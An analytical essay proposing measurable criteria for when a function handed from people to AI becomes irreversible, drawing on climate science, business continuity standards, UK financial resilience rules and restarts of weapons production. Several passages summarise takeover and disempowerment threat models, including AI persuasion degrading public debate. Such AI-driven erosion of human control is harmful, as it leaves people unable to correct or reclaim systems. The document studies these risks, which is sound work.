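# When a Function Handed to AI Can No Longer Be Taken Back: Measurable Criteria for a Point of No Return

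## What it means for a handover to AI to become irreversible

Organisations have begun to transfer recurring work from people to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as deciding insurance claims, writing software and trading securities. For the first months or years, an organisation can usually reverse the transfer because the people who did the work are still available and remember how to do it. Later they retire or move on, colleges drop the courses, the amount of work grows to whatever the AI system can handle, and other organisations come to rely on the output. Even a government that badly wants to take the work back may then be unable to. Writers on AI risk call such a moment a "tipping point", "reversibility threshold" or "point of no return", among other names, but few have said how to measure it.

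### The basic terms

A *function* is a recurring task that society depends on, defined by its output, its volume and the quality required. For a car insurer handling claims for dented doors and cracked windscreens, the output is a decision and a sum of money for each claim, the volume might be 4,000 claims a week, and the quality required might be that customers win no more than three appeals per hundred decisions. A *handover* takes place when the insurer gives the work of its 200 claims handlers to an AI system that then routinely reads the photographs, applies the policy and pays out, while the handlers move to other jobs.

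*Reversal* means that people resume the function. Suppose the insurer replaces the company that runs its AI system with a competitor. This is a *supplier switch*, not a reversal, because a different machine now decides the claims and the insurer depends on AI as much as before. Rules that make it easy to change vendors may be useful for other reasons, but they do not bring the handlers back. Hiring clerks to click "approve" under the machine's proposals does not count as reversal either. A *practitioner* is someone who can perform the function now, without AI, to the required standard, and approving proposals for a year does not show that a clerk can do that.

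People can also take back part of a function. The insurer's customers might get through a bad half-year if handlers decided only the claims of people who cannot get to work without their car, say 800 a week. This would be the *minimum service*, the lowest level of output that keeps the harm bearable. A handover can be reversible at 800 claims a week but irreversible at 4,000.

### Irreversible within what time?

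A handover to AI is hardly ever physically impossible to reverse. Knowledge is sometimes lost for good, as when the last speaker of an unrecorded language dies, but people can learn a skill like pricing the repair of a dented door. With unlimited time and money, they could take back almost any function. A claim that a handover is irreversible is therefore either false or incomplete unless it states how soon people would have to take the function back and what level of service they would have to provide.

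Climate scientists ran into the same difficulty and have a usable answer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines irreversibility in the glossary of its 2021 physical science report, *AR6 WGI Annex VII*. A disturbed state is irreversible "on a given time scale" if recovery through natural processes takes substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". The panel's previous report, quoted in The World's *The climate word of the day is ‘irreversible’* (2014), instead compared the recovery time with the time the system had taken to reach the disturbed state.

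Under the older definition, whether a handover is irreversible depends partly on how long it took. Suppose the imaginary insurer completed its handover in two years and would need five to recruit and train new handlers. The handover would count as irreversible, because five years is considerably longer than two. If the insurer had spread the handover over twenty years, it would count as reversible with the same five-year rebuild, though customers waiting for their money would be no better off. The 2021 wording avoids this problem by comparing the five years with a period chosen because it matters. For a function, the natural choice is the *tolerable disruption*, meaning the longest interruption, or the deepest cut in service, that people can bear before the harm becomes unacceptable.

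The climate definition needs two changes to fit a handover to AI. Carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere naturally, but an insurer has to pay to replace its claims handlers, so a claim of irreversibility should also state how much effort it allows for. The definition also doesn't account for partial recovery, so the claim should state what level of service counts as reversal. A *point of no return* is then the moment after which reversal is infeasible by a stated criterion, within a stated time and at a stated level of service. For the insurer, a complete claim that an auditor could check would be something like "from next June, no recruitment budget under £20 million would have people deciding 800 claims a week within six months". Many scientists leave such details out. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, a review of the field,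 reports that 74.7% of the articles it covers that make substantive use of the terms don't explicitly define them.

Slowness is one reason a change can stick. Another is *hysteresis*, which means that undoing a change takes a larger push than making it did. The standard example is a piece of iron that becomes a magnet in a magnetic field and stays one after the field is switched off. Removing the magnetism requires a field in the opposite direction. An insurer may behave similarly. It lets its handlers go when the AI system becomes 10% cheaper than they are. When the system's price returns to its earlier level, the insurer does not rehire them, because it would first have to pay for recruitment and training, and perhaps only a 40% rise would make that worthwhile.

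A big enough push can still undo a change that shows hysteresis, but a small loss may not be enough to end a handover that a small saving brought about. Hysteresis also means that present prices alone do not determine who is doing the work. At the same price, one insurer may employ people and another may not, because their histories differ.

### Where the question comes from

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that society as a whole could undergo an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, even if no AI system rebels. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people. A state that lives off taxes on its citizens' work has reason to keep them productive, and soldiers can refuse an order. If AI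 systems come to do most of the work, that need disappears, and deliberate steering weakens too, because people who contribute little have little to bargain with. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions lose ground to firms that don't, and the winners use their money to influence politics and public opinion in favour of handing more decisions to AI.

The word "effectively" allows that a return may still be physically possible. Kulveit and his co-authors worry that the change damages the means by which societies normally correct their mistakes, so that nobody is left with both the wish and the power to go back. One mechanism they describe, anticipatory disinvestment, also applies to single functions. Once people expect a machine to take over a skill, firms stop training for it and students stop choosing it, so the supply of practitioners can shrink before the AI system is any good at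 the job. A count of practitioners that begins on the day of the handover may therefore miss earlier losses.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, suggests some indicators of human influence, such as AI's share of economic output, but lists "key thresholds or tipping points" among the problems that research still has to solve. Its subject is also much larger than any single function. A handover can be irreversible without people losing influence over the function. For example, no workforce could connect today's telephone calls by hand at a switchboard, but legislatures still regulate telephone companies. The paper is about whether a great many such handovers together would cause people to lose that influence, which a criterion for one function cannot settle.

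*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models how officials who delegate decisions to AI gradually lose the capacity to contest them, and so delegate more. Policy myopia is the tendency of governments to chase visible crises and neglect slow dangers, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Sahoo defines the *reversibility threshold* as the point beyond which the loss of capacity "cannot be reversed through normal institutional processes". Before this point, institutions can still fund the rebuilding of their expertise. Beyond it, rebuilding would take such a large and prolonged investment that no institution weighing costs against benefits would choose it over the AI system it already has. The threshold shifts with the pace of AI progress, the depth of delegation, and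 the way the losses spread through an institution.

Sahoo leaves the threshold for any real system as a research question. In his simulations, human capacity reaches the threshold after 15 to 20 years in the baseline case, 40 to 50 if skills erode slowly, and 8 to 12 if they erode fast. His printed equation for capacity includes losses from delegation and disuse but no term for training or recruitment, so capacity can hold steady or fall but never rise. As long as delegation continues, it will eventually fall below any threshold. Finding a threshold in all three cases is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than he takes it to be.

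The evidence is also thin. Sahoo's sources for the rate at which unused skills fade include a paper titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. His historical test, a fall in US federal spending on prevention from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, has nothing to do with AI. He also puts prevention at about 86% of all federal spending before the financial crisis, which would imply a total budget of about $174 billion, when the actual budget was in the trillions. The concept is useful, but the dates deserve very little confidence.

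A further objection also applies to Kulveit and his co-authors. Both arguments start from a society in reasonable health and treat the decline of judgement and institutions as a result of relying on AI. If that decline was already under way, say because schools, news media and government had been getting worse at their jobs for other reasons, the process starts closer to the threshold and there is less time than the simulations suggest. The extent of the earlier decline can be disputed, but the point also applies to single functions, where it doesn't depend on a claim about society as a whole. An insurer that was short of claims handlers before it bought an AI system also starts closer to the threshold, and its service "as it was before the handover" may not be worth returning to.

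The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave an earlier and different definition of the point of no return in *The date of AI Takeover* (2020). He defines it as the day on which people who work to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it by much. He argues that this can happen years before any AI system holds political power, and gives three examples. In the first, a superhuman system is still locked in its laboratory, but nobody knows how to make it safe and rivals are about to build their own. In the second, modest AI systems earn so much money throughout the economy that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, AI-powered persuasion has damaged public debate so badly that nobody can get governments to take the danger seriously.

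By this definition, the point of no return could pass while every function in society was still easy to take back. A country might also permanently lose the ability to settle claims by hand while keeping all its power over dangerous AI. The advice about timing still applies to functions. The date to watch is the last one on which action still helps, and it may fall in a year when the service is running very well. Kokotajlo adds that influence might decline over several years and might already have begun to do so. Skills and staff are also usually lost gradually. When the loss is gradual, the point of no return is partly a convention, which is another reason to state the time limit and level of service that define it.

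### Collingridge and the correctable decision

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, came closer to a test of a single decision in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The book is best known for the "dilemma of control". People can easily change a technology early in its life, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). His example was the motor car, whose design was still open in 1908, when nobody could foresee the smog it would cause.

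Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, or "corrigible", meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, that the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and that they can end the damage soon and at small expense. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, identifies the cost of monitoring, the cost of an error when it occurs, and the time it takes to correct. Genus and Stirling add what Collingridge called the control cost, the cost of applying the remedy. The insurer, for example, has to pay people to re-examine a sample of the machine's decisions, loses money on wrong payouts, needs months to bring handlers back, and has to pay their wages.

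Collingridge also studied nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle for signs that a technology would be hard to correct. The signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure. An AI claims system shows few of these for an insurer, which can rent the software by the month. Entrenchment is a more likely problem, because other technologies and habits grow up around the system until changing it means changing them all. Garages start to send estimates in the format the system accepts, and customers come to expect their money within the hour. Collingridge described a related trap in energy planning, the "hedging circle", in which planners build power stations for the demand they expect, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the demand appears. Cheap automatic decisions could similarly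 increase demand for more such decisions.

Croy objects that nobody can estimate the costs of correction when the estimate would be most useful. In 1908, for example, nobody could have priced the monitoring of air pollution, because nobody had thought of it. Corrigibility also costs money, and a developer who cannot predict how bad the mistakes will be cannot know how much to spend on it. This objection seems right against Collingridge's general rule, but it has less force against handovers, because reversing one means returning to something people have done before. On the day before the handover, the insurer knows how many claims handlers it employs, how long it takes to train one and how many claims each processes in a week. It does not know how much the volume will grow afterwards or what others will build on top of the new service, so it has to measure those as they develop. Croy himself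 comes close to this position, since he thinks that most technologies lie somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late.

### Four candidate criteria

A handover's point of no return could be measured by rebuilding time, remaining practitioners, volume and speed, or cost. On the first criterion, a handover is irreversible once people would need longer to restore the required service than society can bear to go without it. The second is met when too few people remain who can do the work unaided and teach it to others. The third is met when there is so much work, or it runs so fast, that no workforce society could muster would keep up by hand. The fourth is met when returning the function to people would cost more than decision-makers would accept and keep paying.

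## How much disruption can be tolerated: limits from business continuity practice

On the rebuilding-time criterion, a handover is past the point of no return when

*rebuilding time > tolerable disruption + time bought*

Rebuilding time runs from the decision to take the function back until people deliver the required service. Time bought is how much longer a disruption can be tolerated because of stocks, overtime or a partial service. A vaccine maker with 60 days of doses in cold storage gains 60 days. An insurer can't stockpile decisions, but it can send each claimant a few hundred pounds in advance or ask its remaining staff to work longer hours.

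Harm starts when the AI system stops, even if nobody has yet decided to rebuild. If the insurer first spends two weeks waiting for its supplier to repair the system, those two weeks also count on the left-hand side of the inequality. In a planned reversal, the system can keep working while new handlers train, and customers may notice nothing. The inequality therefore matters most for forced reversals, when the system has failed or people no longer trust it enough to leave it running.

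### How much time a partial service buys

The imaginary insurer's minimum service is to decide 800 urgent claims a week. Each handler decides 20 a week, so the insurer needs 40 handlers. Suppose customers can tolerate a complete stop of three weeks, by which time 2,400 urgent claims are waiting. If 20 former handlers still work elsewhere in the company and can return at once, they decide 400 claims a week. The queue then grows by 400 a week and takes six weeks to reach 2,400. If they work 25% more hours, they decide 500 a week and the queue takes eight weeks to reach 2,400.

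That is enough if new handlers are ready within two months, but not if recruitment and training take 26 weeks. To stay under 2,400 for that long, the queue can grow by no more than 92 claims a week, so people have to decide 708 a week from the first day. This takes 36 handlers, nearly the whole minimum workforce.

More generally, if D is the longest tolerable complete stop and R is the rebuilding time, people must be able to deliver a share of 1 − D/R of the minimum service immediately. For a few values of D and R, the shares are:

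| Longest tolerable stop | Rebuilding takes 6 weeks | Rebuilding takes 26 weeks | Rebuilding takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 98% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 1 week | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| 3 weeks | 50% | 88% | 97% |
| 13 weeks | none | 50% | 88% |

The formula assumes that all the new staff become useful on the last day. If they become useful at a steady rate instead, the average shortfall halves, and the insurer needs 31 handlers at the start rather than 36. The formula also assumes that work can wait, which is true of a three-week delay in handling a dented door but not of matching blood for a bleeding patient. Even with these allowances, a small emergency team is not enough when rebuilding takes many times longer than people can wait, so the organisation must already have most of its minimum workforce.

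### How continuity planners set the limit

Business continuity planners work to keep an organisation's services going through fires, floods and computer failures. Their standard way of estimating tolerable disruption is a business impact analysis, which traces how the harm from a stoppage grows over time. *Security and resilience* (2021), a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO/TS 22317), is a widely applicable guide to this analysis. ISO reviewed it and confirmed it as current in 2025.

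Senior managers first agree which kinds of harm count and how much of each is too much. ISO's sample thresholds include a financial loss that threatens the organisation's viability, a regulator suspending its licence, a certain percentage fall in new orders, and a leading news story. ISO writes "x" in place of numbers because each organisation has to choose its own.

The managers then pick several points in time, such as one hour, six hours, a day, three days and a week, and estimate the harm at each. Harm rarely grows evenly; contract penalties may build up day by day, while reputational damage can come all at once. ISO tells analysts to assume that the stoppage begins at the worst possible moment. For the insurer, this might be the week after a hailstorm, when urgent claims double to 1,600 a week. The queue then reaches 2,400 in about ten days instead of three weeks, and the tolerable stoppage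 shrinks to match.

The analysis yields three quantities, for which the University of Oxford's *Business Continuity* glossary reproduces the ISO definitions. The *maximum tolerable period of disruption* is the time before the harm would become unacceptable. In practice, it ends when the harm crosses the first of the thresholds. The *minimum business continuity objective* is the lowest level of service the organisation can accept during the disruption, and it corresponds closely to minimum service. The *recovery time objective* is the time within which the organisation aims to resume an activity at a specified minimum capacity. Under ISO, it must not be longer than the maximum tolerable period.

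Top management does this exercise for whole products and services. The people who run each activity then repeat it for their own part and list what they would need to restart, including the number of staff and the knowledge, skills and qualifications required. They may need more people than usual to clear a backlog. If the insurer restarts with 2,400 claims waiting and wants to clear them in twelve weeks, it needs ten handlers on top of those who deal with new claims. Top management approves the results, and the organisation repeats the analysis periodically, for example every year, and after any significant change, which would surely include handing claims decisions to an AI system.

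A careful analysis of this kind gives a usable figure for the right-hand side of the inequality. The left-hand side is rebuilding time, an estimate of how long rebuilding would actually take. It is easy to confuse this with the recovery time objective, which is a target and can be far shorter. Since ISO's rule keeps the objective within the maximum tolerable period, a plan that follows the rule will always appear to satisfy the inequality, whether or not anybody could do the work in that time. An insurer can write "five days" in its plan even if it no longer employs any claims handlers.

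The analysis can also undercount harm to customers, because ISO defines impact as the effect of a disruption on the organisation. Its list of possible impacts includes health, safety and the environment, but customers' losses are counted mostly through the complaints, lawsuits and lost sales they cause. An insurer whose customers cannot leave quickly might therefore be able to afford a two-month stop. ISO also acknowledges that some people who supply the estimates overstate their requirements and others understate them. A department has reason to overstate the urgency of its work if it wants a bigger budget, and to understate it if it wants approval for an AI system.

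### Impact tolerances in British finance

British financial regulators have turned a similar idea into a legal duty, and they count harm to people outside the firm. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects consumers and markets, require firms to list their "important business services" and set an *impact tolerance* for each. The PRA defines this as the maximum tolerable level of disruption, which firms must express as a length of time and may combine with other measures. For example, a firm might limit how long a service can run below a set percentage of its normal capacity.

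The PRA sets the limit at the point where any further disruption would put at risk the firm's own soundness, the protection of insurance policyholders or, for large enough firms, the stability of the financial system. The FCA's limit, according to its *Operational resilience* (2026), is the point where further disruption could cause clients intolerable harm or threaten the financial system or orderly markets. Firms must assume that the disruption has already happened and disregard its cause and likelihood. This approach suits a handover to AI because a customer waiting for money is in the same position whether the AI system failed, its supplier went bankrupt or a court ordered the insurer to switch it off.

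Actual tolerances can be very short:

- The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches over the financial system as a whole, decided in March 2021 that the system should be able to make payments by the end of the day on which they fall due, as the Bank of England's *Thematic findings 2022 cyber stress test* records.
- International principles that central banks and securities regulators agreed in 2012 ask payment and settlement systems to plan for critical computers to resume within two hours.

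The PRA's guidance also gives hypothetical examples. In one, a firm that holds securities for asset managers judges that a disruption would harm its customers after six hours and put its own soundness at risk after eight. In another, an outage begins to threaten the country's financial stability after five days.

If payments can be disrupted for only a few hours, there is no time to recruit and train clerks to process them. Under the inequality, the function is therefore past the point of no return unless enough clerks are already standing by. By this criterion, bulk payments crossed that point when banks computerised them, decades before anyone considered giving them to AI. That is correct, but it means the criterion does not distinguish a dangerous new dependence from an old one that society has learned to manage.

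Recovery must be reliable as well as fast. The PRA does not count a service as within its tolerance if the service is running but its data or output cannot be trusted, and it accepts that suspending a service can sometimes do less harm than continuing it. The Financial Policy Committee makes the same allowance for payments. If the insurer rushed untrained staff into deciding 800 claims a week and they got a third of them wrong, it would meet its volume target without restoring the function.

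### Severe but plausible: what the tests have found

Firms have to test whether they can stay within the tolerances they set, using "severe but plausible" scenarios. They choose these scenarios themselves, drawing for example on past incidents and near misses, and can make them harder by removing more resources or removing them for longer. The test may be a paper-based discussion, a simulation or an exercise on live systems. The PRA wants firms to include scenarios in which they expect to exceed their tolerances, so that managers and supervisors can learn where the limit lies. It does not expect firms to stay within tolerance in every scenario, and some could not if, for example, the power or telephone network went down. The joint policy in the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* replaces "severe" with "extreme" for payment systems and other market infrastructure.

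The PRA gave firms until 31 March 2022 to identify their services and set tolerances, and until 31 March 2025 to show that they could remain within them. A year after the second deadline, the FCA reported significant work and good progress, but recognised that many firms would find it hard to stay within their tolerances after a severe cyber attack or a major supplier outage. A forced reversal would probably begin with such an event.

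According to *UK operational resilience rules* (2026), the law firm Covington's summary of the detailed findings, some firms told the FCA that they could recover from any scenario, but without evidence that they had tested this sufficiently. Some had mapped their computer systems thoroughly but neglected the other resources that a service depends on, such as people and outside suppliers. Others had never tried out their communication plans. The PRA also expected firms to improve their testing, according to *UK Deposit Takers Supervision* (Gerken and Wallis, 2026), a letter sent to bank chief executives in January.

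These findings show how much a self-assessment can differ from a measurement, even when the law requires the assessment, the board approves it and a supervisor reads it. An insurer's statement that it "could always go back to manual processing" deserves no more trust than the claim that no scenario could defeat it. The findings provide little evidence about whether people could take over from machines, because the regulators did not ask that question.

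In its guidance, the PRA says it is unlikely to accept a complicated business model as an excuse for exceeding a tolerance, but that it may accept rapid technological change, because improving resilience under those conditions can take time. This is sensible for a firm caught out by a sudden change in its systems. It could also give an excuse to a firm that adopted AI faster than it prepared for the AI to fail.

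### Exit plans

Regulators also expect a firm that outsources a service to know how it would end the arrangement. The PRA holds a firm responsible for staying within its tolerances whether or not it uses a supplier, including one in the same corporate group. For important outsourcing contracts, both sides should write and test contingency plans. British rules distinguish a planned exit, such as a move to a cheaper competitor, from a *stressed exit*, in which the supplier has failed or become insolvent and the firm must leave quickly.

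The European Union and Australia have comparable rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep documented and tested exit plans showing how they would move the computer services that support their critical functions to another provider or bring them back in-house. Australia's standard CPS 230, in force since July 2025, requires banks, insurers and pension funds to set three limits for each critical operation: the longest interruption they would tolerate, the most data they could lose, and the minimum service they would maintain while running on alternative arrangements. The minimum service limit is useful for handovers because firms must state in advance how much of a function they would have to keep going by other means.

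A firm can usually satisfy an exit plan without taking the function back from AI, by switching suppliers or running an AI model on its own computers. Exit plans reduce dependence on AI only if they name people who would do the work.

Gerken and Wallis connect the subject only loosely with AI. They warn that AI can amplify firms' existing reliance on a small number of suppliers. In a separate passage, they tell firms to maintain and test contingency, exit and stressed exit plans, and not to rely solely on a supplier's word about its resilience. The letter sets no separate exit duty for AI systems. The British authorities have been preparing to supervise the most important suppliers directly, under a regime for "critical third parties". The PRA's *Prudential Regulation Authority Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) forecast that they would name the first of these suppliers later in 2026. Direct supervision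 could make a supplier less likely to fail, but it would not shorten the time people need to take over.

### Two returns to manual work

Recent outages give some idea of how much work people can do without their usual software. On 3 June 2024, criminals attacked the computers of Synnovis, which runs pathology laboratories for several large London hospitals and for family doctors in the south-east of the city. Without the software that carried requests and results, staff used paper and delivered results by hand. The laboratories could do only a fraction of their normal work and reserved it for the most urgent patients. Because hospitals could not match blood at the usual speed, they used more O-type blood, which is safe for most people, and the blood service had to appeal for donors.

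The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed about 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,700 planned operations, and full recovery took months. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. The manual service protected most emergency care for a long time, but few planners would have called this much disruption and harm tolerable in advance.

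On a Friday night in September 2025, an attack disabled check-in and boarding software made by Collins Aerospace, which airlines share at Heathrow, Brussels, Berlin and other European airports. Staff checked passengers in by hand, in some cases writing out boarding passes. For Monday, the third day of manual work, Brussels Airport asked airlines to cancel about half of its departures because a secure version of the software was still not ready. Disruption at some airports lasted for more than a week.

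Taking a function back from AI would probably be harder than these cases suggest. The laboratory scientists and check-in agents had lost their software, but they did these jobs every day and knew which samples were urgent and which documents a passenger needed. An insurer whose claims handlers left three years ago would have to find people as well as paper forms. On the other hand, both attacks came without warning, and an organisation that had prepared for manual work might do better. Two cases are too few to yield a general percentage, but they suggest that people deprived of their usual software can lose half of their output or more, even when their skills are intact.

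### Where the method fails

A firm sets its own tolerance and may not see the harm its failure does to others. A Bank of England official quoted in PYMNTS's *BoE Urges UK Payment Firms to Upgrade Operational Resilience* said that payment and settlement companies should consult their users and the wider market more than they had when setting their tolerances. The Financial Policy Committee's end-of-day limit for payments is an exception, because it applies to the system rather than to one company. The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, has been developing a similar concept, the "systemic impact tolerance objective". For most functions outside finance, such as sorting job applications or maintaining a hospital's software, nobody has the task of setting a limit for society.

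Recovery plans that would work for one firm can also fail when many firms need them at once. Suppose ten insurers use the same AI system, and each plans to hire 40 temporary claims handlers if it fails. Agencies have 120 such people, enough for any one insurer. But if the system fails for all ten, they need 400 handlers, and most of the insurers get nobody. Rebuilding then takes far longer than each insurer measured on its own. The tolerable length of a disruption may also shrink. When one bank's payments stop, a customer can often pay from an account elsewhere, but not if the other banks have stopped too. Governments can sometimes extend the tolerable period by postponing tax deadlines or forbidding evictions, though a firm can't count on that in its own plan.

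Some outages hit many organisations at once, as the CrowdStrike incident of 19 July 2024 did. The FCA's *Operational resilience* pages contain lessons from it for financial firms. Tests of such events are less common than tests of a single firm, and those that exist are fairly narrow. In the scenario for the Bank of England's 2022 cyber stress test, an attacker and a malicious insider altered payees' details at two firms at the same time (Financial Institutions News, 2023). The 2024 test was wider and covered both providers and users of wholesale services (those between financial institutions). It was voluntary and exploratory, according to the Bank of England's *Thematic findings 2024 cyber stress test*.

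The 2024 test modelled a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer one. Financial Institutions News reports that some participants had not tested all their available workarounds, and that participants did not fully understand how the Financial Policy Committee's tolerance applied to their decisions. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) notes that some wholesale payments are so complex and specialised that firms may be unable to substitute another service or transfer them. A group of organisations that has never rehearsed a joint failure of its AI systems should expect larger gaps in testing and understanding than these institutions, which rehearse regularly.

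Continuity plans generally assume that the same technology will come back, which is their most serious limitation when applied to AI handovers. The FCA reports that firms have invested in protected data stores, back-ups that nobody can alter, standby data centres and new processing centres to stay within their tolerances. These work well for restoring a computer system after an attack, but they don't help if the AI system itself has turned out to be unsafe, because even a perfect back-up restores the same fault. Continuity plans include manual workarounds mainly to cover the hours or days until the repair is finished, so planners have little reason to ask whether people could do the work manually for a year.

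An insurer might truthfully report that it can restart its AI claims system in four hours without knowing whether people would need six weeks or three years to take over the work. Fallback drills could partly answer this if the staff are still there. If they have left, the nearest evidence is the measured restart times of organisations that had to resume making something they had stopped making.

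## How long a stopped function takes to restart: evidence from weapons production

Weapons factories provide some of the best-documented restarts, because governments sign dated contracts and auditors later compare deliveries with promises. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 added to this evidence by creating sudden demand for weapons that the United States had stopped buying or bought only in small numbers. AI did not cause these lapses; in most cases the Army thought it had enough weapons. But its suppliers then faced the same problem as the insurer, because they needed people to do work that few of them had done recently.

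### The parts of rebuilding time

Rebuilding time has six parts. After the decision to restart, somebody has to find the money and sign contracts. The organisation then has to recruit and train people, obtain equipment, and replace obsolete inputs, meaning parts, materials or data that nobody supplies any more. Next, someone has to check that the new output meets the required standard, a step called qualification. Finally, output has to grow from the first acceptable unit to the level people need.

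Adding up the six parts would overstate the total because some of the work can happen at the same time. Steps that must follow one another add to the total, but among steps that run at the same time, only the longest counts. Suppose the insurer's 26 weeks of recruitment and training consist of 8 weeks to recruit and 18 to train. Technicians also need 12 weeks to restore the old claims software, and trainees can't start without it. Training then begins in week 12 and ends in week 30. Recruiting faster would not shorten this. Restoring the software four weeks sooner would save four weeks, but restoring it even earlier would save no more because the recruits would not have arrived. If the board also takes six weeks to release the money before anyone can start, the total rises to 36 weeks.

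A restarted function can produce its first output long before it reaches full output. Suppose only five experienced handlers are left to teach, and each can supervise four trainees. The first 20 trainees start deciding claims in week 36, together handling 400 a week. The next 20 finish training 18 weeks later, so the insurer reaches its minimum service of 800 claims a week only in week 54. The inequality between rebuilding time and tolerable disruption should use week 54, although the first 20 trainees slow the growth of the queue before then.

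### The Stinger missile

The Stinger is a missile that a soldier fires from the shoulder at low-flying aircraft. By 2022 the United States had not bought one for about 18 years. The Army had full stocks, was extending the life of its existing missiles, and wanted a modern replacement. Then the United States sent Ukraine more than 1,400 Stingers in about two months, and eventually over 3,000.

*Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) reports that the Pentagon received extra funds on 1 May 2022 and placed an order within 20 days, using a type of contract that lets work begin before the two sides have settled the terms. In late April, the manufacturer, Raytheon, had said it did not expect a large replacement order until 2023 or 2024 (Selinger, *Increasing Stinger missile production will take time, Raytheon CEO says*).

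Production was much slower. Some electronics in the seeker head, the part that guides the missile to its target, were no longer sold, so engineers had to redesign them. Rocket motors were also in short supply. Workers assemble the missile by hand, and most of those who knew how had retired. According to Defense One's *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production*, Raytheon brought back retirees in their seventies to teach new employees, using blueprints from the late 1970s, and took old test equipment out of warehouses. Automating assembly would not have saved time, because Raytheon would have had to redesign the entire seeker and then put the weapon through a lengthy certification.

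Raytheon's president, Wes Kremer, told Defense One in June 2023 that missiles would start to come off the line after about 30 months, largely because of the time needed to set up the factory and train people. The chief executive of its parent company stressed the redesign of circuit cards instead. It is hard to tell from outside which of these determined the timeline. It is also unclear whether Kremer was counting from the order, which would put the first missiles in November 2024, or from the interview, which would put them in December 2025.

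Loidolt reports that by late 2025 both the Pentagon and the manufacturer expected no deliveries from the May 2022 order until at least mid-2026, four years after it was placed. It is unclear whether the missiles then arrived. In July 2026, Raytheon's parent company, RTX, announced that it would double Stinger production with help from German and Dutch firms, but it gave no delivery figures for the 2022 order (RTX, 2026).

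*Facing obsolete parts, Raytheon struggling to replace Stingers sent to Ukraine* (Breaking Defense, 2022) reported that a small line was still making Stingers for a foreign customer, so Kremer's description of the missile as out of production for 20 years was not quite accurate. Production had stopped and restarted seven times to fill foreign orders. A completely idle line might therefore have taken even longer to restart.

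The small line was also less useful than it looked because the foreign customer supplied many of the obsolete parts, so Raytheon could build that customer's missiles without finding replacements. An insurer that keeps a few handlers for unusual claims could similarly overestimate its ability to process claims by hand if those handlers rely on repair estimates from the AI system.

### Why some missile lines grew faster than others

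Loidolt compares the Stinger with three other weapons that the United States sent to Ukraine: the Javelin anti-tank missile, the GMLRS guided rocket, and the PAC-3 MSE, which shoots down aircraft and other missiles. The government placed orders quickly for all four. Output nevertheless followed very different paths:

| Weapon | First fielded | Orders before the 2022 invasion | Change in output, 2022–2024 |
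|---|---|---|---|
| Stinger | 1981 | No US orders for 18 years | Stagnated |
| Javelin | 1996 | Barely enough to keep the line open | Up 14% |
| GMLRS | 2005 | Over 26,000 rockets in 2017–2021 | Up 40% |
| PAC-3 MSE | 2015 | Over 1,000 missiles in 2015–2021 | Up more than 100% |

Loidolt attributes the differences in production growth to orders placed before the crisis rather than money spent during it. Regular orders keep suppliers in business and help managers see which parts will soon be unavailable. For example, the makers of GMLRS had already bought a lifetime supply of certain chips and had begun setting up a second source of rocket motors. Technical complexity can't explain the differences, since production of the most advanced of the four weapons grew fastest.

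The age of the weapons could explain it, however. Output grew more for newer designs, and parts for newer weapons are more likely to be on sale. Four cases are too few to separate the two explanations, and Loidolt says that his cases are neither random nor perfectly comparable. Still, the details of the Stinger and GMLRS cases support his account of how regular production reveals problems early. This suggests that an organisation that has handed work to AI may benefit more from spending money to keep people doing some of that work than from spending a larger sum after a failure.

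Production can also be slow on an active line. *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, put production times at about 42 months for PAC-3 MSE missiles and 53 months for the larger THAAD interceptors.

Refilling a stock takes even longer than restarting production, as does clearing the insurer's backlog of claims. The United States fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles in its 2026 war with Iran and can make about 600 a year. Its stock won't return to the pre-war level until late 2030 or early 2031, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years*.

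### Artillery shells and the slowest step

The United States never stopped making its standard 155-millimetre artillery shell, so this is a case of raising production to full rate rather than restarting it. The Army made about 14,000 shells a month before Russia invaded Ukraine. After sending Ukraine more than three million, the United States aimed to make 100,000 a month by October 2025.

The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026) examined the effort. In March 2026, five months after the deadline, output was 36,000 shells a month. According to Vandiver (2026), the Army had achieved about a quarter of the increase it wanted, after spending $4.5 billion on production of the shells between February 2022 and September 2025. *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (Minadeo, 2025) reported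 that the Army was already claiming 40,000 a month in the summer of 2025, so output may have levelled off.

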